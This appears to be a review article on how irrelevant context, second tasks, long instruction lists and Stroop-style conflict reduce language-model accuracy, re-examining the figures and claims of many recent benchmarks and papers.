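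Suppose there are 100 distractors, each as long as the answer passage, and c is zero. If the margin is 8 for easy distractors and 1 for hard ones, then a is about 0.03 and b is about 36.8, so one hard distractor has the same effect as roughly 1,100 easy ones. The table lists the resulting weights beside Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, although that experiment had about ten times as many distractors as this example.

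| Hard share | Weight on the answer passage (example) | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.97 | 87% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| 5% | 0.35 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 70.5% |
| 40% | 0.06 | 66% |
| 80% | 0.03 | 62.5% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 62% |

In the example, the first ten hard distractors cause 80% of the total loss of weight, so partial filtering helps little. Replacing 50 of 100 hard distractors with easy ones raises the weight from 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing the last ten raises it from 0.21 to 0.97. Accuracy in the experiment followed a similar pattern. It was 3.5 points higher at a hard share of 40% than at 80%, but 14.5 points higher at zero than at 10%.

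### From attention to accuracy

Gao and colleagues measured the margins in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of its attention components that do most to locate relevant text. Margins were about 7 to 10 for easy distractors and 2 to 3 for hard ones. The average gap between the two was 5.83, so a token in a hard distractor draws about 340 times as much attention as one in an easy distractor. The gap was widest when hard distractors were rare, so the first few do even more harm.

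These measurements support the formula's main assumption, but the link between attention and accuracy is inferred. With 1,000 distractors and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, the formula gives the answer passage a weight of about 0.83 when no distractors are hard, 0.11 when 10% are, and 0.01 when all are. Accuracy fell only from 87% to 62% over the same range. One likely reason is that the model learned some answers in training and can give them without the passage. If so, accuracy levels off partly because distractors could hardly affect those questions.

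Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention and performance in the same trials. Liu planted a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and tested whether five small open-weight models could complete the code. The attention weight on that sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the other text hurt performance, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until the weight dropped to about 0.35, then fell steeply below that.

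A threshold like this would make the decline abrupt. In the worked example, the weight reaches 0.35 at five hard distractors, so a model with that threshold would hold steady through the first few distractors and fail over the next few. But Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether accuracy would change too, and larger models may have no such threshold.

The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because Liu's strongest distractors gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text showed which code was right. Contexts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these distractors on average, so a guess among the codes would be right about 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy of 11% to 21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more is therefore less of a failure than it seems. When contexts of up to 2,048 tokens contained sentences in the same format but no conflicting code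 for the river, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

### Shorter context or cleaner context

Filtering out distractors makes a context cleaner and shorter. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues ran two filtering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they started with 80% hard and 20% random distractors and removed only hard ones. In the second, they started with 20% hard and 80% random distractors and removed only random ones. Both contexts shrank from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in the same steps.

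Accuracy rose about equally in both versions until 47,000 tokens remained. The results diverged only at the last step, when hard distractors made up 3% of the first context and 97% of the second. The researchers also shrank the context while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose in all three cases, and the curves mostly overlapped. They concluded that ordinary filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, and that removing hard distractors in particular helps only when almost none are left. They recommend making the initial search more precise, even if it finds fewer relevant documents.

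The attention formula doesn't fully explain this result. In the second version, the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens, so removing random passages should hardly have helped if they drew as little attention as easy filler. Either random passages draw more attention than that, or length does harm in some other way. The steps were also too coarse to show where recovery begins, because the share of hard text in the first version fell from 44% to 3% in one step.

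How much length alone lowers accuracy depends on the filler and the model. Liu found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence, left Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 96% or higher. Gao and colleagues lengthened the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with easy filler, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by 2 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.5. Qwen2.5-7B lost 34 points when the filler was random Wikipedia passages.

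An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues seemed to isolate the effect of length by hiding the filler from the model's attention while keeping the positions it occupied, and accuracy still fell. When Liu tried this on the code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Such long gaps do not occur in training, so the method probably overstates how much length lowers accuracy when the task is to find a fact. Reasoning may be more sensitive to length. On multiple-choice exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

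### How the type of distractor changes the loss

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared types of distractor over a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, uses 11 existing test sets on document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. It adds one of three distractors to each question: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with chat histories and 38.3% with hard distractors.

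The paper reports drops of up to 80%, but that figure comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on averaging its scores with the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. With hard distractors, the model's score on a retail customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which helped pull its harmonic mean from 32.4 to 6.3, a drop of 80.6%. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean falls by 38.3% and the ordinary average by 29%.

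Losses also varied widely between tasks. Hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of document questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. These comparisons tested only one level of distraction. Lee and colleagues also varied the number of hard distractors from zero to ten, but they measured the model's uncertainty, which rose steadily, instead of its accuracy. They found that models wrote longer reasoning when distractors were more similar to the question, yet accuracy still fell. In people, extra effort can keep performance steady.

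Some similarities between distractors and the needed material matter more than others. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked models to find one record among 300, keeping the total length about the same. Claude Sonnet 4 was right every time when the other records were unrelated, covered the same topic, or shared a surname with the right one, but its accuracy fell to 88.9% when they had the same format.

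The same researchers hid a fact and several decoys in text from a novel. GPT-4o found the fact in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. They describe this as a threshold-like transition, but ten trials per length are too few to establish one. If the failure rate were the same at every length, all six failures would fall in the three longer texts about 15% of the time.

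Newer models lost much less accuracy in a test with real documents. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) asked 270 questions about long documents, such as papers and financial reports, first with the source document alone and then with two or four others added. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 76.3% with the source document alone, 73.7% with two added documents on a similar topic, and 70.7% with four. When the added documents were chosen at random and similar in length, its accuracy was 76.7% with two and 74.8% with four.

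Grok 4.3 lost about one point with two similar documents and six with four, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between 71% and 74% in every condition. None of the three showed a clear front-loaded decline, although differences this small are uncertain. An average can also stay flat while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Luo and colleagues excluded near-duplicates of the source document, which may have kept the losses small.

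### Irrelevant detail in arithmetic

Irrelevant material can also disrupt a calculation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* with GSM-DC, a benchmark of generated word problems about quantities such as the number of shops on a campus. They added 1 to 15 statements about quantities that the solution did not need. On five-step problems, Grok 3 Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

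The scoring may account for part of these losses, because a solution counts only if every equation is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. Accuracy on the final answer remained higher, but the problems use arithmetic with only five possible answers, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

Yang and colleagues describe the decline as steady and report that the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of irrelevant statements and δ measures the model's sensitivity to them. A δ below 1 means that errors rise fastest at the start. For Grok 3 Beta, they put δ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, but the second value does not fit their results. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, which implies a δ of about 0.13, and a δ of 0.49 would push the error rate above 100%. The test also doesn't show how much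 damage the first irrelevant statement did, because it started with one already included. Other shapes are possible, and models showed a U-shaped response to distractors on the puzzle benchmark CogniLoad.

### Training with distractors

Training on distractors can make a model much more resistant to them. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems each. On problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, the maximum in the training data, a copy trained without distractors scored 35.9%, while a copy trained with many scored 78.0%. The second copy did just as well as the first on problems without distractors. Training with distractors helped much less on problems with more than 15 steps, where the two copies scored 13.2% and 18.6%.

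The training method also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers to questions with distractors, its average score with hard distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the score to 31.5 when only correct answers were rewarded, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for picking out the helpful information. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained less from the combined reward, rising from 41.6 to 44.4.

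*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model released in the second half of 2026. Adding irrelevant documents initially lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and by 10% after its developers trained it on questions with irrelevant context. They compared only prompts with and without such documents, so it is unclear whether the training made the decline more gradual or delayed its start.

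## Second tasks and long lists of instructions

A model has to act on a second task or an extra instruction, whereas it can ignore a distractor and lose nothing. When the property manager asks for every rent in euros as well as the notice date, the assistant has to produce both. Researchers have measured how much these additions lower accuracy on the original task, and how the loss grows as instructions accumulate.

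### One problem presented in different ways

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, introduced CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem fixed and changes how the prompt presents it. It varies the number of distractors, their similarity to the problem, the presence of a second task, the order of the statements, and whether the prompt states a detail or leaves the model to infer it. The benchmark uses three kinds of problem:

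- Chain problems describe five steps in which one material turns into another, and ask what the last material came from.
- Arithmetic problems track a quantity, such as how many tarts someone owns.
- Analogy problems show codes that follow a hidden rule, such as adding an exclamation mark, and ask for the next code.

Five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 200 problems in every condition. The second task was to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing the working.

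| Main problem | No second task | Remember words | Count a word | Multiply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogy | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B distorts the arithmetic averages. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 73.0% when it also had to remember words, and to 70.0% when it also had to multiply, perhaps because the extra instructions changed how it laid out its answer. The other four models averaged 95.8% with no second task, 92.4% when remembering words, and about 89% with either counting or multiplying.

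Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer. A model could therefore have kept its score up by guessing the product or the word count, just as people under load often neglect a less important task. If so, the table understates the interference.

Rearranging the prompt lowered accuracy more than any second task did. Shuffling the statements within each arithmetic problem lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and mixing the statements of all ten problems in the prompt lowered it to 55.1%, even though each statement was still labeled with its problem and line number. In chain problems, replacing the name of one material with "the latter" lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%. These changes added almost no text, so prompt length and the number of tasks are poor measures of load on their own.

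The benchmark has only one level of each second task, so it can't show the shape of that decline. It does have several levels of distractors, and the same five models declined differently on arithmetic and analogies. On arithmetic, average accuracy fell only slightly from 89.3% with no distractors to 86.8% with 19, then fell more steeply to 75.3% with 49. On analogies, it dropped from 75.5% to 51.4% with the first four distractors, then to 38.3% with 19. The decline on analogies levels off partly because the prompt lists only three possible rules, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

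### Second tasks on contracts and research papers

Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on real documents. Each prompt contained five research papers or five passages from commercial contracts, and the main question was about one of them. The second task was to summarise the other documents or answer questions about them.

Summarising lowered the F1 scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two to three points out of 100. Answering the other questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.1 points on contracts and 13.3 on papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 8 on each. Both Qwen3 models lost more than 17 points on contracts. The larger loss may be due to cross talk between similar tasks, since answering several questions resembles the main task more than summarising does.

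Extra contract passages did more harm than a second task. GPT-5's F1 score was 68.5 with the relevant passage alone, 61.1 with four others added, 49.5 with 19 and 40.8 with 49. The decline was again steepest at the start, at 1.9 points per passage over the first four and 0.3 per passage over the last 30. F1 also penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so these scores are not the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly.

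### A load score from inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network computes activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. Gupta and colleagues use these activations to calculate an Extraneous Load Score before the model writes anything. They reduce the activations to 30 measurements, including their average size, how much they change between layers, and how closely the context's activations match the question's. They then train a small neural network on pairs of prompts that contain the same problem, so that it gives a higher score to the prompt with more load.

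On new problems, the score separated prompts with a second task from prompts without one almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the probability that a random high-load prompt scores above a random low-load one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was lower, at 0.705, for prompts that left details to be inferred. The score hardly changed when the problems themselves got harder, even where accuracy fell from 57.4% to 0.8%. It therefore does not simply measure difficulty, and it would not flag failures that difficulty causes.

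The score often failed on a kind of load missing from its training. Its AUC was then 0.458 for second tasks, 0.470 for inferred details and 0.579 for similar distractors. It did better with shuffled statements (0.754) and the number of distractors (0.989). Just four pairs of examples raised its AUC for second tasks to 0.971. The score seems to detect particular kinds of load included in its training, so a tester could not rely on it to detect a new one.

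The researchers then tried to reduce the harm by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They weakened the part of the activations associated with larger losses while two Qwen3 models read the documents. F1 rose by an average of 0.42 points across 12 settings, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The benefit was small compared with the losses. Extra questions about contracts lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 17.8 points, and steering recovered about 1.4, with a standard error of 1.0.

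### Solving the second task or only reading it

A second task also adds text, which may hurt a model's performance even if the model ignores it. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, separated the effect of the task from that of the text by inserting sums between the words of a sentence. Seven models answered a yes-or-no question about the sentence without the sums, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. Half the sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender, so a model that relied on common sense instead of grammar would misread them.

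GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to misread more implausible sentences when they solved the sums than when they ignored them, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, accuracy fell about as much when they ignored the sums as when they solved them. Without the trials in which models ignored the sums, the second task would have seemed to cause losses that came from the added clutter.

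The 14 people whose data the researchers kept understood 92% of implausible sentences without sums, 84% when ignoring sums and 75% when solving them. Emura and Sugawara discarded trials with a wrong answer to the sum, for models as well as people, so their results omit cases in which a person or model failed both tasks.

### Forgetting a formatting instruction

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a similar ability in models with 90 prompts, each with a writing task and a formatting rule, such as avoiding commas or ending with a certain phrase. Mittal then added other work, including one, three or five school maths problems, and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the rule.

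| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |

All three models followed the rule less often with five problems than with none. Two models appeared to recover at three problems, but this may be due to chance, because the margins of error are 7 to 10 points there and about 13 at five. The results are too noisy to distinguish a gradual decline from an abrupt one.

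A second task can make it unclear what a rule covers, as well as adding load, so many of the failures may not be forgetting. One prompt asked for a song that finished with the word "Peace!" and nothing after it, then asked for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, so the program counted the reply as a failure. Mittal sorted 187 failures by type, and 169 fall into categories defined by the model following the rule in one part of its reply but not another.

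Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% with a different prompt that put the rule under a heading and repeated at the end that the model should follow it. But the prompt also removed the original writing task, which shortened the replies and left only one task for the rule to cover. In a separate experiment with one to five rules, Mittal changed only the reminder, and average compliance rose by 2 to 6 points.

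The formatting rules also lowered accuracy on the added tasks. Mittal's most striking example is o4-mini's maths accuracy, which fell from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three problems with one, but this comparison changes the number of problems as well as the rule. On a single problem, adding the rule and reminder lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's by 3 points and Llama's by 11. There is therefore evidence of interference in both directions, but it is much weaker than the drop to 27% suggests.

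Mittal did not test three problems without a rule. If o4-mini solved each independently with 93.3% accuracy, it would get all three right 81% of the time, so the number of problems alone would not explain a score of 27%. But the score rose to 53.7% with five problems, when a growing load should have lowered it. Scoring only the last number in the reply could have distorted the results, as could the 2,048-token limit on replies, which for o4-mini included its reasoning.

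### Remembering without a prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, tested whether assistants bring up an earlier fact when it becomes important. In one example, a user mentions a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In a second version, the user adds an unrelated request to the later message. A third version removes the danger beforehand, so a reminder would be a false alarm.

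| Model | Reminder given | Reminder given despite an added request | No false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 96.7% | 87.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o lost 41 points when one request was added. GPT-5.2 lost 25 points without reasoning but only 7 at high reasoning effort, with about as many false alarms at both settings. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped it notice relevant facts. If reasoning had only made it issue more reminders, false alarms would have increased too.

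In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o acted on the earlier fact unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations but in under 40% in the longest. The models still had the information. When asked about the fact directly, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens, so a standard recall test would have missed the decline.

Zhang and colleagues also placed a competition maths problem between the fact and the moment to mention it. Qwen3-235B gave the reminder about 76% of the time after 3,000 tokens of reasoning on the problem and 40% after 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 47.1% of the time after solving the problem and 37.8% after failing. They attribute this gap to failed attempts leaving less spare reasoning capacity.

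The evidence for that explanation is weak. With 272 successes and 143 failures, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15, even if every trial were independent. The reasoning also remained in the conversation, so longer attempts left more text between the fact and the point where it was needed.

### Up to 500 instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. Each of 20 models had to write a business report that included every word on a list. The lists ran from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten, and each test was run five times. The score was the share of listed words that appeared in the report.

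They describe three patterns. In threshold decline, a model stays near-perfect up to some number of instructions and then gets worse, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did. In linear decline, which they report for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performance falls at a steady rate. In exponential decline, it drops quickly and levels off at a low score, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. The table gives the share of words included, with the approximate number of words in brackets.

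| Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 99.6% (50) | 97.8% (98) | 86.8% (217) | 34.4% (172) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
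| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

The labels make the patterns sound more distinct than they are. GPT-4.1 also had a plateau, losing less than 3 points between 10 and 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more slowly after its plateau than GPT-4.1 did, so a decline that starts at a threshold is not necessarily abrupt.

The front-loaded declines are largely explained by the scoring, which measures the percentage of requested words that a model includes. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 42 words whether the list had 100 or 500. A model that always included 42 would score 84% on a list of 50, 42% on 100, 17% on 250 and 8% on 500, which is close to what Haiku scored. Haiku may have written reports of ordinary length whatever the size of the list, since its response time hardly changed, and some of the requested words would probably appear in any business report.

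o4-mini's decline was different, because the number of words it included fell from 217 to 172 when the list grew from 250 to 500. Its average response time also dropped, from 436 seconds to 29. Response time is only a rough measure of reasoning, but a drop this large suggests that o4-mini stopped working through the list. A tester who measured only accuracy would have seen a breakdown without this clue to its cause.

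Models tended to miss more words from the last third of the list than from the first, and this gap was widest at moderate loads of around 150 to 200 instructions. The gap narrowed on longer lists, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret as a change from selective to uniform failure. But they measure the gap as a ratio of error rates, which has to approach one when a model misses nearly every word.

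### How newer models compare

The plateau now occurs at longer lists. Arize reproduced the original results in 2026 with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then found the roughly tenfold improvement in newer models. That gain applies to instructions to include single words, which are among the simplest kinds of instruction.

Even a few instructions can cause failures when they are more demanding. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 rules about matters such as structure and wording. The strongest model's chance of following all the rules fell below 50% at seven rules, and for 12 of the models it fell below 50% at three or fewer. Kutomanov reviews a test that used long, real-world instructions that mixed rules on form, content and tool use. The best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions in full.

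The first of these papers describes the declines as phase transitions, a term for abrupt changes of state, but it counts a success only when a model follows every rule. With seven independent rules, 90.6% reliability on each gives a 50% chance of following them all, so the decline in reliability on each rule may be mild. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites work by Harada and colleagues that fitted a formula relating the score for individual rules to the score for following all of them, in five families of models.

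### Bottleneck, competition or effort

A strict bottleneck, like the one Pashler proposed for people, fits the model results poorly. Almost any second task should worsen performance under such a bottleneck, yet four of Emura and Sugawara's seven models did no worse when they solved the sums than when they ignored them. The load score also failed to transfer, which is evidence against a single state of overload, although different kinds of load could strain the same mechanism and affect the activations differently. A limit on how much a model writes in one reply could still act as a bottleneck, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's constant word count is consistent with such a limit.

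Instructions might instead compete for influence within the context. In TriggerBench, GPT-4o could report the earlier fact when asked but often failed to act on it, which supports this explanation. The evidence from lists of rules is mixed. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* found only weak dependence between rules, and no choice or arrangement of them prevented the decline. That makes strong conflicts between particular pairs unlikely, but each added rule could still slightly weaken all the others. Compliance with each rule should then fall as the list grows, whereas if rules fail independently, it should stay the same while the chance of following all of them falls.

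The best evidence for a trade-off in reasoning effort comes from GPT-5.2, whose performance fell much less when a request was added if it reasoned for longer. In IFScale, o3's score at 500 words rose from 51.6% at medium effort to 62.8% at high effort. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower at 500 words with its reasoning mode (39.9%) than without it (42.9%). Mittal suggests that o4-mini used reasoning on the format that it needed for the maths, but testing that would require counting the reasoning tokens used on each.

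These explanations can overlap, and most of the experiments changed several things at once. Gupta and colleagues did vary one kind of load at a time, which leaves open how different kinds combine. For the property manager's request, a tester could separate the explanations by scoring both the notice date and the rents in five versions of the prompt:

- the lease question alone
- the lease question with the conversion request included but marked to be ignored
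- both tasks in one reply
- both tasks in separate replies, with the same documents and instructions in the prompt each time
- both tasks in one reply, with more reasoning allowed

If accuracy on the notice date falls even when the model ignores the request to convert the rents, the added text itself is lowering accuracy. If accuracy falls only when the model converts the rents, but recovers when the two tasks are done in separate replies, that would point to a bottleneck. If it recovers when the model reasons more, that would point to too little effort. If neither change helps, competition within the context becomes more likely. A tester with access to the model's internals could then increase the attention on one instruction and check whether the model follows it better and the others worse.

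## Two reports of collapse and the disputes over them

Two widely discussed papers reported that AI models fail almost completely when a simple task gets longer. In June 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, which tested whether models could name the colours of printed words. A year earlier, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles. Both teams attributed the collapse to a basic limit of the models, but critics replied that the tests had caused much of it.

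### Naming colours in a long list

In a Stroop test, people see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. When the word RED appears in green, the answer is green, but most adults are so used to reading that "red" comes to mind first. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment, people took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. The conflict added about half a second per item. The ink colour did not slow reading, and children who cannot yet read show little interference.

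Psychologists use the test to measure executive control, the ability to keep following a goal when a more automatic response competes with it. The written word is a misleading cue, and each extra word on the list adds load.

Patel, Wang and Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of word lists and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes five conditions:

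- colour words in matching ink
- colour words in conflicting ink
- a mixture of matching and conflicting words
- neutral words from the office
- strings of the letter X

PNAS Nexus' press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting lists fell from 91% with 5 words to 15% with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds the figure for 20 words. The last column multiplies accuracy by list length.

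| Words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Colours named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

GPT-4o named about five colours correctly whatever the length of the list, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku included a roughly constant number of requested words in its reports. A model that names the first few colours and then starts reading the words would produce this curve. Checking accuracy at each position in the list would show whether this happened. Accuracy also fell faster at first, dropping 34 points as the list grew from five to ten words and only 7 points over the last twenty.

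Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result looks more like a breakdown. It scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40, so the number of colours it named correctly fell from about 15 to about 10. But the researchers tested no length between 20 and 40 words, so the decline could have been gradual or abrupt. The score counts individual words, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause either model's decline. In one published example, Claude got 70% for naming 7 colours out of 10.

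Dolan gives lower figures for conflicting lists, with GPT-4o at 1% for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10% for 40. These probably come from the mixed lists, where accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. Random guessing would do better, scoring about 17% with six possible colours, for example. A score near zero therefore suggests that the models were reading the words, while GPT-4o's 15% on a conflicting list could also come from guessing. In a January 2025 abstract accompanying their *Supplementary Materials*, Patel, Wang and Fan described the decline as a fall "toward chance levels", but in the published abstract they call it a "near-total performance collapse".

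An experiment with shorter lists suggests why mixed lists are harder. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) showed 13 open models images of two colour words and asked for both ink colours. When the second word named a different colour from its ink, InternVL 3.5 4B got the ink colour wrong 2.5% of the time if the first word also conflicted with its ink, but 17.5% of the time if the first word matched. Reading a matching word gives the same answer as naming its ink, so that answer may lead the model to read the next word instead of naming its ink.

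### What the easier lists rule out

The other conditions narrow down the cause. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that the models made no mistakes on strings of X as long as the colour words they replaced. They could therefore see the colours, keep their place in the list and write out enough answers. They also read the words nearly perfectly. Length alone and conflict in a five-word list each did little harm, but length and conflict together did a great deal of harm.

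Accuracy on matching lists also stayed high, with a dip at 40 words, but this is weaker evidence because a model that ignored the colours and only read the words would score 100%.

The strings of X don't show where the conflict arises. A model that accepts images has an image encoder, which turns the picture into activations for the rest of the network. The encoder may represent the ink colour clearly when there is no word to read, but less clearly when the word names another colour. Later parts of the network would then have little information about the ink colour, however well they followed the instruction.

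Image input may make Stroop errors worse, but it can't be their only cause, because models also make them without images. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the task in which a label stated the colour. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on conflicting ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models answered with the written word on 37.6% of conflicting items, compared with 4.2% for people. The models answered each item separately, so they didn't have to write a long list of answers either.

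Some failures in related tests occur because the model misunderstands the question. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), models had to answer "What color is the word in this image?", which can refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. Most gave the written word. But when the instruction asked explicitly for the ink colour and nothing else, one model was right only 31.1% of the time. Patel and colleagues also showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a ten-word list without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop test but got three of the ten colours wrong.

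### Do transformers lack executive control?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built around attention weights. Patel and colleagues conclude that this design limits how well a model can resolve conflicts over a long context. Patel told Dolan that attention can only weaken the tendency to read, whereas human executive control can suppress it. On this view, the weakened tendency can still take over as the list gets longer.

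Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others. Every model they tested is a transformer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the design from those of the training data, which contain far more reading than colour naming. A fairer test of the design would train a transformer and a different kind of network on the same data. Patel also said that models could probably handle longer lists with more training, but that this would be a task-specific skill, not a general form of control.

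Hu's experiment is evidence that transformers can learn something that works like control. Twelve of the 13 models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word had also conflicted, a pattern psychologists call conflict adaptation. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, named every colour correctly in every condition, as did the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Hu then searched InternVL 3.5 4B for features that were more active after one conflicting word followed another. Setting them to zero raised the error rate on conflicting words from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a conflicting one. Errors on matching words hardly changed. The features therefore help the model name the ink when the word disagrees with it. Hu accepts that a conflicting first word may simply make the instructions clearer, and two words are too few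 to show whether the effect lasts through a list of 40.

Comparing accuracy alone also ignores that people slow down to stay accurate. In the original experiment, they took 74% longer on conflicting words. A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it can put more work into an item only by writing more. Patel considers written reasoning a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the word. That may be right if the question is whether a network can suppress reading without help. But people are allowed to slow down, and an assistant with a reasoning mode will often use it.

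Running code is closer to cheating, because the program does the task. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 in its thinking mode can write and run code that solves the test perfectly. Patel said that some models were inconsistent about whether they used code. That inconsistency matters more in practice, because an assistant that sometimes checks with a tool and sometimes relies on its first answer would be hard to predict, even if it were always right when it checked.

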